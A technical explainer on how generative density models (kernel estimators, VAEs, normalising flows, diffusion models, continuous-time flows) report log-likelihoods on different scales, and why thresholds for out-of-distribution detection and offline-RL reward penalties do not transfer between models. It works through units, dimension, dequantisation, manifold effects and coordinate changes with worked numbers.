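# Why log-likelihood scales differ between generative models, and what this does to out-of-distribution thresholds

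## Density models and the threshold rule

A density model learns from a set of examples and then assigns any new input a probability density, a number that is high where the examples were common and low where they were rare. Engineers use such models as a safety check. An input with a very low density is probably out of distribution (OOD), meaning that it did not come from the distribution that produced the training data. There is no good reason to trust a system trained only on in-distribution (ID) data to handle an OOD input. The check flags any input whose density falls below a cut-off, which is set on the model's own scale.

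Those scales differ a great deal. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, fitted five kinds of density model to the same recordings of a simulated two-legged walker. They printed the negative log-likelihood of each on test data, a measure of fit for which lower is better:

| Kernel density estimator | Variational autoencoder | Normalising flow | Diffusion model | Continuous-time flow |
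|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.939 | 2.863 | −21.292 | 750,839.06 | −17.98 |

Four of the five values lie within 25 units of one another. The fifth is three quarters of a million away.

### Density and log-likelihood

If a thermometer's readings are spread evenly between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, the probability of a reading between 20.02 and 20.03 is one tenth, because that interval covers a tenth of the range. Dividing this probability by the interval's width, 0.01 degrees, gives a density of 10 per degree. A density can be larger than 1, though a probability cannot, because density is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume when the input has many dimensions. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability of that region, which for the thermometer's whole range is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The probability of any one exact reading is zero. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018)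 make the same point about neural networks in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, where they explain that the density at a single data point can't be interpreted as a probability.

The log-likelihood, or log-density, of an input is the natural logarithm of its density, measured in nats. For the thermometer's density of 10, it is about 2.3 nats. If the readings had spread over ten degrees instead, the density would be 0.1 and the log-likelihood about −2.3, so positive log-likelihoods are ordinary. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the same quantity with its sign reversed, usually averaged over a test set. An NLL of −21.292 can therefore be correct. It corresponds to a density of roughly 1.8 billion, which is so large because each walker input has 23 dimensions. An average factor of about 2.5 per dimension is enough to produce it.

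Researchers use log-densities partly because the densities themselves can be too small for a computer to store. Densities multiply across independent dimensions, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. If each contributed a factor of 0.1, the density would be 10 to the power −3,072, far below the smallest positive number that 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. Its natural logarithm is about −7,074, which is easy to store.

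Density models are usually fitted by adjusting their parameters to minimise the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Up to sampling error, the divergence equals the average NLL minus the entropy of the true distribution. That entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, but it is unknown, so we cannot tell from the NLL alone how close the model is to the true distribution.

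### The rule and its two uses

The threshold rule classifies an input x as OOD if its log-density log p(x) is below a chosen threshold τ, and as ID otherwise.

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) describes an ideal case in which the choice of τ would hardly matter: if a model has learned the true distribution, an input outside the support of the training data has a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so any finite threshold catches it. Real models give such inputs finite scores. At best, OOD inputs score lower than ID ones, and τ then has to be set in the gap between the two groups, wherever that gap falls on the scale.

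The threshold rule predates deep learning. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* addressed a problem in industry, where it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error, gave a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and tested it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit him with first proposing to detect OOD inputs by a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood of a generative model (a model that describes a data distribution, usually well enough to produce new examples from it). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using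 Typicality*, list him alongside Tarassenko and colleagues (1995) and Parra and colleagues (1996), and call the one-sided threshold one of the most common ways to find outliers.

In its simplest use, the rule is a yes-or-no detector. The system pairs a density model with a classifier and makes no prediction for inputs that score below τ, because the classifier was probably trained on too few similar examples to be reliable there.

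A graded version appears in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything out. Some methods fit a model of the environment to the record and let the agent practise inside it. The simulated trajectories can drift into situations that the record barely covers, where the environment model is unreliable and may promise rewards that do not exist. Tumay and colleagues therefore reduce the predicted reward whenever the simulated step has a low density:

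penalised reward = predicted reward − λ · tanh(max(τ − log p(x), 0))

The inner part is the shortfall, the number of nats by which the input falls below the threshold. It is zero for anything above τ. The hyperbolic tangent maps the shortfall to the range from 0 to 1, and the penalty weight λ sets the maximum penalty. If τ is −5 and λ is 0.3, an input at −5.5 loses about 0.14 of reward and an input at −8 loses about 0.30. An input at −500 also loses 0.30, because the penalty is saturated and no longer changes with the score. Nearly all of the change in the penalty occurs in the first two or three nats below the threshold. Like a detector, this penalty requires a well-placed τ, but it also requires a nat to mean roughly what its designer assumed.

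### Ranking well and deciding well

Testing a detector raises two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the model ranks ID inputs above OOD inputs, and the second is whether a particular τ separates them.

Here "positive" means ID, the convention that Tumay and colleagues use. A true positive is an ID input that the rule accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts. Some papers reverse this convention, including *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, where a false positive is an ID input that the test rejects. Raising τ lowers the true positive rate and the false positive rate, or leaves them unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots one rate against the other over all possible thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input.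 A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

Now take five invented log-likelihoods. Three ID inputs score −2, −3 and −4, and two OOD inputs score −9 and −11. There are six ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input, and the ID input wins every time, so the AUROC is 1. What the rule does with these scores depends on τ:

| τ | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | Correct decisions |
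|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| −6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| −20 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |

The rule rejects all five inputs at a threshold of −1 and accepts all five at −20. In both cases, its accuracy averaged over the ID and OOD groups is 50%, the same as chance. Adding 100 to all five scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC is still 1, but the threshold of −6, which had separated the two groups perfectly, now accepts all five inputs.

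This happens outside toy examples too. Tumay and colleagues found that one of their detectors had a high AUROC but performed close to chance because they had set its threshold too conservatively. Many papers on OOD detection lead with AUROC because it needs no threshold. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports it together with the false positive rate at a threshold chosen separately for each model so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Both measures are sensible ways to compare detectors, but neither shows whether a fixed τ would still work after a change of model.

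A model can also rank unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones, and then no one-sided threshold will separate them correctly. In a well-known 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored pictures of house numbers from a set called SVHN. In bits per dimension, which is the NLL divided by the number of dimensions and by ln 2, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Glow therefore gave the unfamiliar images a higher average log-likelihood, by nearly 2,300 nats per image. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, showed the same reversal. The reversal did not occur when Glow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

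In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that part of the problem comes from the difference between a high density and a typical one. Morningstar and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-dimensional Gaussian. With unit variance, the log-likelihood is highest at the centre, at about −92. Random draws almost never land near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. Their log-likelihoods average about −142, with a standard deviation of about 7. A point at the centre would therefore pass any threshold that rejects only low likelihoods, although it looks nothing like a real sample.

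Reversed rankings, a fault within one model, have received most of the attention. Mismatched scales are a separate problem that can arise between two models even when both rank every input correctly, as in the example with five invented scores.

### Five families of density model

**Kernel density estimators** are the oldest of the five and use no neural network. The estimator places a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on every training example, and the density at a new point is the average height of all the bumps there. This gives a true density, computed exactly, but how well it fits depends on the bump width the user chooses.

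**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) have an encoder network that turns an input into a range of plausible short codes and a decoder network that turns a code back into a distribution over inputs. Computing the exact density would require averaging over every possible code, which is infeasible, so researchers usually compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead, which never exceeds the model's true log-likelihood.

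**Normalising flows** use a chain of invertible transformations to map the data distribution to a simple one, typically a standard Gaussian. An input's log-likelihood is the log-density of its transformed point under the simple distribution, plus a correction for how much the transformations stretched or squeezed the space around the input. This gives an exact log-density. Examples include Glow and RealNVP, the flow used in the walker comparison.

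**Diffusion models** learn to reverse a fixed procedure that adds noise to each training example in many small steps. The common denoising version gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, computed by adding up one term per step. Certain diffusion models can also be rewritten as a differential equation, which gives a numerical estimate of the log-likelihood itself.

**Continuous-time flows**, or neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), replace the chain of separate transformations with a smooth motion. A network specifies the velocity at every point and time, and a numerical solver uses it to move the input to the simple distribution, accumulating the change in density along the way. The formula is exact, but the computed density is approximate because the solver takes finite steps and many implementations estimate the change in volume by random sampling.

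Ding and colleagues make much the same distinction. VAEs and denoising diffusion models give only a lower bound on the likelihood, while methods based on a change of variables give the exact likelihood or a close estimate. Generative adversarial networks give no likelihood.

Apart from sampling noise, a lower bound above τ guarantees that the model's true log-likelihood is also above τ, but when the bound is below τ, the true value could be on either side. A loose bound therefore makes the rule reject too many inputs. Numerical error in a continuous-time flow can raise or lower the score. An "exact" log-likelihood is the model's own log-density computed without approximation, but the model may still have learned the data poorly.

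### Changing the model under a fixed threshold

A model's offset is the typical level of its log-likelihoods on ID data, and its spread is how much they vary around that level. With the signs reversed, the walker figures give average log-likelihoods of about −0.9 for the kernel density estimator, +21.3 for the normalising flow and −750,839 for the diffusion model. Suppose an engineer sets τ at −6, about five nats below the first model's average. If the flow then replaces that model, the rule rejects an input only when it scores more than 27 nats below the flow's average. This could loosen the safeguard slightly or make it useless, depending on the flow's spread, which can't be determined from the average. If the diffusion model is used instead, an input with an average score is about 750,000 nats below the threshold, so the detector rejects it and the penalty is saturated.

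Can anyone who has tuned a threshold or a penalty on one density model keep it when another takes that model's place?

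## Theory: a log-density has no absolute scale

Part of the difference in log-likelihood scales comes from how the data are represented rather than from the models. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so its value depends on the units of the data. It also depends on the number of features, rounding and preprocessing. Engineers usually settle all of these before they fit any model.

### Units

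The thermometer in the previous section gave readings spread evenly between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees Celsius, with a density of 10 per degree and a log-density of 2.30. In Fahrenheit, the same readings cover 0.18 degrees, so the density is 5.6 and the log-density is 1.71. In thousandths of a degree Celsius, the same readings cover 100 units, and the log-density is −4.61.

The general rule follows from the fact that relabelling a point doesn't change its probability. Let y = f(x) be an invertible change of coordinates. A small interval of width dx around x becomes an interval of width |dy/dx| · dx around y, and both intervals contain the same probability. Dividing by the widths gives

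new density at y = old density at x ÷ |dy/dx|

With several dimensions, f turns a small box around x into another small box, usually a slanted one. The ratio of their volumes is |det J(x)|, the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, which is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

new log-density at f(x) = old log-density at x − ln |det J(x)|

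The density rises where f squeezes points together and falls where f spreads them apart.

Standardisation, for example, subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If 23 features each have a standard deviation of 0.1, this stretches every axis tenfold, and every log-density falls by 23 ln 10 = 53.0 nats. In the walker comparison, the kernel density estimator and the normalising flow were about 22 nats apart. Preprocessing can therefore shift log-densities more than the choice between those two models does.

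Some researchers keep an image's colour values on a scale from 0 to 256, and others divide them by 256 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The division adds ln 256 to the log-density for each value, so the log-density of an image with 3,072 values rises by 3,072 ln 256, or about 17,035 nats. Glow's average of 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a log-likelihood of about −7,376 nats on the 0-to-256 scale and about +9,659 nats on the 0-to-1 scale.

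These shifts are easy to correct. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that a linear change has the same Jacobian determinant everywhere, so it leaves the ranking by density intact. Moving τ by as much as the log-densities restores every decision, but the engineer has to know the scaling constants exactly. If two teams standardise the same 23 features on different samples, and one team's standard deviations are all 5% larger, their log-densities differ by 1.1 nats. A shift of that size can raise the reward penalty for an input at the threshold from zero to 80% of the maximum.

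A change of units does not affect comparisons between models as long as both models score the same data in the same coordinates. The average NLL and the entropy of the true distribution shift by the same amount, so their difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, stays the same.

### Dimension and bits per dimension

Suppose now that the units are fixed and only the number of features, d, grows. For a standard Gaussian, the log-density at x is

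log p(x) = −(d/2) ln(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. For a random draw, this sum has mean d and variance 2d. The average log-density is therefore −(d/2) ln(2πe), or about −1.42 per dimension, and its standard deviation is √(d/2). Both the offset and the spread grow with d.

The engineer in the previous section set τ about five nats below the average ID score. For a standard Gaussian with a perfect model, the effect of that margin depends heavily on d:

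| Dimensions | Average log-density | Standard deviation | ID inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| 23 | −32.6 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 100 | −141.9 | 7.1 | 23% |
| 3,072 | −4,359 | 39.2 | 45% |

A margin that rejects almost no normal inputs when there is one feature rejects nearly half of them when there are as many features as in a small image. The spread can grow even faster in real data, because square-root growth relies on many independent contributions. If something like overall contrast moves all of them together, the spread can grow in proportion to d.

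Bits per dimension, which divides by d, removes most of the growth in the offset. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) interprets it as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. A uniform distribution over 256 values needs 8 bits, and the paper's best model needed 3.00 on CIFAR-10. Bits per dimension still depends on the pixel scale, and both figures would be 8 lower on the scale from 0 to 1.

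Dividing by the number of dimensions also makes large differences look small. On a 3,072-dimensional image, a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension is 0.1 × 3,072 × ln 2, or about 213 nats. Papers often print two decimals, and that rounding alone can shift the log-likelihood by more than 10 nats in either direction.

*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that a model can have a good average log-likelihood even if nearly everything it generates is noise. Its example is a model that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. This mixture's density is at least one hundredth of the good model's density, so no image's log-density falls by more than ln 100 = 4.61 nats. That is about 0.002 bits per dimension, which would be too small to notice in a benchmark table. But under the reward penalty in the previous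 section, a drop of 4.61 nats could take an input from no penalty to almost the maximum.

### Whole-number data

Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A distribution over whole numbers has no density, because all its probability is on isolated points of zero width. A continuous density fitted to such data can have a narrow spike at every whole number, and narrower spikes give a higher log-likelihood.

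Suppose a model treats all 256 pixel values as equally likely and spreads the probability of each one over an interval of width w. Its density at each of those values is 1/(256w). For an image with 3,072 values, the log-density is −17,035 nats when w = 1 and about +4,186 nats when w = 0.001. The best model of van den Oord and colleagues scores lower, at about −6,388 nats (3.00 bits per dimension), even though the uniform model has learned nothing about images. Testing on held-out images would not reveal the problem, because their pixel values are whole numbers too.

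The standard remedy is dequantisation, which adds uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. A value of 137 becomes a random number between 137 and 138, and the noisy data do have a density. Spikes at whole numbers no longer raise the likelihood, because nearly all the noisy values fall between them.

Theis and colleagues show how the score on noisy data relates to an actual probability. Let q be the model's density, x an image with whole-number values and u the noise. Define Q(x) as the integral of q over all noisy versions of x, which fill a cube with sides of length 1. Then

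average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log Q(x)

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Q(x) is a probability, so neither its logarithm nor the averaged score can be positive. The two sides are equal only when q is constant across the cube. For a single colour value, suppose q is 0.015 on half of the interval and 0.005 on the other half. Q is then 0.01, with a logarithm of −4.61, while the average of log q is −4.75. A gap of this size in each of 3,072 independent values would total about 442 nats.

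Dequantisation gives continuous models and models of whole-number pixels a common scale. Van den Oord and colleagues model pixels as discrete and note that such a model can be treated as a density that is constant on each unit interval, in which case the formula above holds with equality. A continuous model's score is usually slightly lower than the log-likelihood under its own Q. The comparison also requires noise exactly one pixel step wide. Because the noise is random, an image with a score close to τ can pass on one draw and fail on the next.

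### Data on a thin surface

Redundant measurements, like rounding, can confine data to a region of zero volume. If two of a robot's 23 sensors always give the same reading, every record lies on a 22-dimensional surface inside the 23-dimensional space. A density can then rise without limit on that surface and still integrate to one.

Many researchers think images behave like this on a much larger scale. According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data of interest lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) surveys the evidence and reports that estimates of this lower dimension for common image sets are orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values.

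Suppose a model adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around the surface. Each missing dimension then contributes −ln(σ√(2π)) to the log-density on the surface, so making σ ten times smaller adds 2.3 nats per missing dimension. The total increase would be 2.3 nats for one duplicated sensor and about 6,900 nats for an image set with 3,000 missing dimensions.

A higher likelihood need not mean a better model here. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, illustrate this with data that take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a pair of Gaussians centred on those values. The table gives the average log-likelihood with the correct weights and with badly wrong ones:

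| σ | Correct weights (0.3 and 0.7) | Wrong weights (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 3.08 | 2.49 |
| 0.001 | 5.38 | 4.80 |

At any fixed σ, the correct weights score 0.58 nats higher than the wrong ones. But the wrong weights at σ = 0.01 score much higher than the correct weights at σ = 0.1, so a fitting procedure can raise the likelihood more by narrowing the Gaussians than by getting the probabilities right. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues fitted a variational autoencoder to these data, it assigned a probability of only 0.53 to the value 1.

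When data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, a model's likelihood can grow without bound even if the model learns the wrong distribution on that surface, a failure called manifold overfitting. "Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models" proves that for essentially any smooth distribution on the surface, some sequence of densities converges to it while rising to infinity everywhere on the surface. Test likelihood can't reveal the error, because the test data lie on the same surface. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the data makes the likelihood finite in principle, but it did not prevent the problem in the paper's experiments.

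The 2024 survey adds a result that holds however the model is trained. If a sequence of full-dimensional densities converges to the correct distribution on a thin surface, the densities must grow without bound arbitrarily close to every point of the surface and come arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere off it. A model of such data therefore can't be both accurate and numerically stable. In practice, training stops and computers have finite precision, so every reported value is finite. How large it is depends on training time, architecture and numerical safeguards, which differ between models.

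Variational autoencoders can have an unbounded likelihood even when the data don't lie on a surface. Their decoder often outputs both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, construct such a decoder with only one hidden unit. Its mean is always the same training example, and its variance shrinks towards zero for some latent codes and stays near one for the others. The density at that example goes to infinity, while the wide Gaussians keep the density at every other example above a fixed positive value. The total log-likelihood therefore goes to infinity, although the model is useless.

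Requiring the variance to stay above some minimum ξ fixes this. Mattei and Frellsen show that the log-density of a p-dimensional input then can't exceed −(p/2) ln(2πξ). With 23 features, this maximum is −21.1 nats if ξ is 1, 31.8 if ξ is 0.01 and 84.8 if ξ is 0.0001. Lowering ξ by a factor of 100 therefore raises the maximum by 53 nats, the same amount by which the whole scale shifted in the standardisation example.

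### Coordinates that change the ranking

A change of units moves all scores equally, but a non-linear change of coordinates doesn't, because its Jacobian determinant varies from point to point. Take a standard Gaussian variable x and transform it in two ways. One is its cumulative distribution function Φ(x), the probability of a draw below x, and the other is tanh(x + 2). The table gives the log-density of three points in each system:

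| x | In the original coordinate | After Φ(x) | After tanh(x + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.92 | 0 | −2.92 |
| 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 2 | −2.92 | 0 | 3.70 |

In the original coordinate, the points at −2 and 2 are equally rare. Φ makes the distribution uniform, so no point is rarer than any other. After the hyperbolic tangent, the point at 2 has a higher density than the centre. Kasieczka and colleagues tried both transformations on a two-dimensional version of this problem, with anomalies centred at 1 in each dimension. A continuous-time flow detected the anomalies reasonably well in the original coordinates but failed after Φ. After the hyperbolic tangent, selecting the lowest-density inputs systematically missed the anomalies, because they now lay where normal data had high density.

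Kasieczka and colleagues give a realistic example from particle physics. Each simulated collision produces two jets, or sprays of particles, with masses m₁ and m₂, and physicists often take the logarithm of each mass before fitting a model. This multiplies the density by m₁ × m₂. For example, an event with both masses at 0.1 and a density of 0.5 ends up at 0.005, while an event with both masses at 1 and a density of 0.02 stays at 0.02, so the two swap places. When Kasieczka and colleagues selected the 1% of events with the lowest density, first using the masses and then their logarithms, the two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the fitted densities, but the factor m₁ × m₂ would change the rankings even if the densities were exact.

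A constant correction to τ cannot undo this, because keeping the same decisions after taking logarithms requires replacing τ with τ + ln m₁ + ln m₂, which varies from event to event.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates in which the density at every point x equals s(x). They assume a perfect model, which rules out estimation error as the cause. The change stretches only the last coordinate, by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point, which divides the original density p(x) by that factor and leaves s(x).

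Le Lan and Dinh show that this can happen in two or more dimensions even when the distribution of the transformed data is fixed in advance, for instance to a standard Gaussian, as in many flows. For any two points, some change of coordinates exchanges their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. It maps the data to a uniform cube, rotates a small region so that the two points swap positions, and maps everything back.

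Testing for typical rather than high densities has the same problem. In coordinates where the distribution is uniform, every point has exactly the average log-density, so every point passes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that typicality depends on which feature one measures. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is atypical in its distance from the origin, which is near √d for most draws, but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is near zero for most draws.

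Le Lan and Dinh argue from the explicit principle that, with unlimited data and capacity, a detector's decisions should not depend on how someone chose to represent the same objects. They accept that people rarely change the representation deliberately to defeat a detector, but point out that camera settings, image processing and downsampling all transform the data for reasons unrelated to anomalies.

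They also construct a case in which ordinary pixel coordinates fail. Almost all pixels in an image are near-black, with colours spread over a cube 10 units wide. About one in a thousand is white, with colours spread over a cube 1 unit wide. Both groups have a density of about 0.001. A few pixels of one dark grey have a density of 0.0001. A density threshold therefore flags the grey pixels, which a person would hardly notice, and passes the white ones.

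The argument assumes that the true ID density is positive everywhere. If OOD inputs fall where that density is exactly zero, it stays zero under any smooth invertible change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, so a perfect model would detect them in all such coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh correctly reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. But the density far from the data could still be extremely small, and ordinary preprocessing might not stretch space enough to hide the difference. The theorems show that density-based detection isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it fails in commonly used coordinates.

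### When a density threshold is the best test

In apparent contrast, *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that no detector has a higher AUROC than a threshold on the true ID density if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed in the chosen coordinates.

The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two known distributions. The best score is the ratio of their densities:

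r(x) = p_OOD(x) ÷ p_ID(x)

For any false positive rate, a threshold on the ratio r(x) = p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) gives the highest possible true positive rate. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order has the same AUROC. If p_OOD is a constant c wherever ID inputs can occur, then r(x) = c/p_ID(x), so ranking inputs from lowest to highest ID density is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest ratio. Bishop had already used the assumption that p_OOD is uniform to justify a density threshold as the best decision rule, and Järve and colleagues extend the argument to AUROC.

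"Best" need not mean good. If the ID data are also uniform over the same region, the best possible AUROC is 0.5.

The two results are compatible because a distribution that is uniform in one coordinate system is generally not uniform in another. In the collision example, a threshold on the density of the masses is optimal if anomalies are as common between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.9 and 1.0, while a threshold on the density of the log-masses is optimal if they are as common between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.5 and 1.0. Le Lan and Dinh show that changing coordinates can produce almost any ranking, and Järve and colleagues show in their proof which assumption about OOD inputs would make each ranking the right one. An engineer who picks coordinates and thresholds the density is implicitly making such an assumption.

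The assumption that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed is implausible in pixel coordinates. Images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like static, but the OOD inputs engineers worry about are usually other photographs, faulty sensor readings or unfamiliar scenes.

Li and colleagues give a simple example of what can happen when the assumption fails. The ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The perfect ID model has an AUROC of 0.855, because it wrongly scores inputs far to the left as likely OOD. A model with its mean very far to the left fits the ID data terribly, but it ranks inputs by how far left they lie, which is the optimal order for this problem, so its AUROC is 0.921. Improving a model's likelihood can therefore make it a worse detector.

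Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of coordinates always makes the OOD data uniform, and leave the proof to future work. For a known OOD distribution with a positive density on a convex region, the mapping to a uniform cube that Le Lan and Dinh use would already be such a change of coordinates. But constructing it requires knowing the OOD distribution, and an engineer who knew that could compute the ratio r(x) directly.

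## What number each model family reports

Two models can report different numbers for the same input even when both use the same units. Sometimes they have fitted different distributions. In other cases the reported number isn't the log-density of the fitted distribution, because it is a bound or an estimate, or lacks a constant. Testing the models on a dataset with a known density can distinguish these causes.

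Suppose every input has 23 independent features and each feature follows a standard Gaussian. The walker inputs also have 23 features, though their distribution is more complicated. Let S be the squared length of an input, ‖x‖². The true log-density is

log p(x) = −21.14 − S/2

S averages 23, so the true log-likelihood averages −32.64, with a standard deviation of 3.39, as in the earlier table of standard Gaussians. No input scores above −21.14. The figures below for this dataset were calculated directly, not measured in an experiment, and they assume unlimited training data.

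### Kernel density estimators

With N training examples x₁ to x_N, the estimator is

p(x) = (1/N) Σ K(x − xᵢ), where K(u) = (2πh²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖u‖²/2h²)

Here h is the bandwidth, the width of each bump. With unlimited data, the estimate is the true density blurred by the kernel. Blurring adds the two variances, so the fitted distribution has a variance of 1 + h² in every feature:

| Bandwidth h | Average log-likelihood | Standard deviation |
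|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −32.90 | 2.71 |
| 1 | −34.86 | 1.70 |
| 2 | −41.94 | 0.68 |

A wider kernel lowers the scores and narrows their spread. At a bandwidth of 2, the spread is only a fifth of its true value. With limited data, a very narrow kernel makes the density close to zero in the gaps between training examples, so ordinary new inputs score extremely low.

The factor (2πh²)^(−d/2) is the same for every input, so a program can leave it out without changing the ranking. With bandwidth h = 1 and d = 23 dimensions, its logarithm is −21.14, so leaving it out raises the average score from −34.86 to −13.72.

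This omission probably explains an impossibly high value in the walker comparison. Tumay and colleagues report an average log-density of about −0.94 for a kernel density estimator that uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1.0. In 23 dimensions, one such kernel has a log-density of −21.14 at its peak, and an average of these kernels can't be higher. If the constant is missing, the correct average is about −22.1, and the gap between the kernel density estimator and the normalising flow grows from 22 nats to 43.

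Tumay and colleagues also speed up the sum by including only the 100 training examples nearest to x. A program can divide this shortened sum by N or by 100. Dividing by 100 gives scores that are higher by ln(N/100), or 9.2 nats for a million training examples.

### Variational autoencoders

The ELBO replaces the infeasible average over all possible codes z with an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, q(z|x):

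ELBO(x) = average over q(z|x) of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior over codes. The ELBO is lower than the model's log-likelihood by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given x, which is zero when the two distributions match.

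The decoder's variance can matter much more than this gap. Take a linear VAE with 16 code dimensions, the number that Tumay and colleagues used, and fix the decoder's variance at v. The code can describe only 16 of the 23 directions in the data. For v below 1, the best-fitting model gives those 16 directions their correct variance of 1 and the other seven a variance of v:

| Decoder variance v | Average log-likelihood | Standard deviation |
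|---|---|---|
| 1 | −32.64 | 3.39 |
| 0.5 | −33.71 | 4.69 |
| 0.1 | −56.08 | 18.92 |
| 0.01 | −363.02 | 187.1 |

At v = 0.1, the model gives the seven remaining features a standard deviation of about 0.3 around zero, but their actual standard deviation is 1, so almost every normal input is extreme under the model. A small variance still raises the highest possible score, as the earlier limit on the decoder's variance implied, but it lowers the scores of real data. If training could adjust v, it would settle at 1 for this dataset, and the model would recover the true density.

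None of the loss at v = 0.1 comes from the bound, because a linear VAE's encoder can match the true distribution of codes exactly. Suppose the encoder instead has the right mean but twice the right variance. For two Gaussians with the same mean, when the first has r times the variance of the second, the divergence from the first to the second is

(r − 1 − ln r)/2 nats per dimension

With r = 2 and 16 code dimensions, the gap is 2.5 nats and the average ELBO is −58.5. This gap is small compared with the 23 nats lost to the decoder's variance, but it is enough to raise the reward penalty for an input at the threshold from zero to almost the maximum.

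Drawing several codes tightens the bound. The importance-weighted bound draws K codes from the encoder and computes

log [ (1/K) Σ p(x, zₖ) / q(zₖ|x) ]

On average, this estimate equals the ELBO when K = 1, and it approaches the model's log-likelihood as K grows. In the example with the doubled variance, 100 codes reduce the gap from 2.5 nats to less than 0.1. Tumay and colleagues score inputs with this estimate. Its value depends on K, so a threshold tuned on the ELBO can be slightly too low for it. Because the codes are random, the same input can also receive a different score each time.

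### Normalising flows

A normalising flow applies the change-of-variables formula to a learned transformation f:

log p(x) = log N(f(x); 0, I) + ln |det J(x)|

A flow computes the log-likelihood without a bound or random sampling, so the only error is rounding. A flow that models the example data perfectly therefore gives log-likelihoods that average −32.64, with a standard deviation of 3.39.

An imperfect flow can have nearly the same average log-likelihood as a perfect one but a noticeably different spread. If the fitted variance is 1.1 instead of 1 in every feature, the average falls by only 0.05 nats, to −32.69, but the standard deviation shrinks from 3.39 to 3.08. The 1st percentile of ID scores rises from −41.95 to −41.16. A benchmark that reports only the average NLL would barely show this change.

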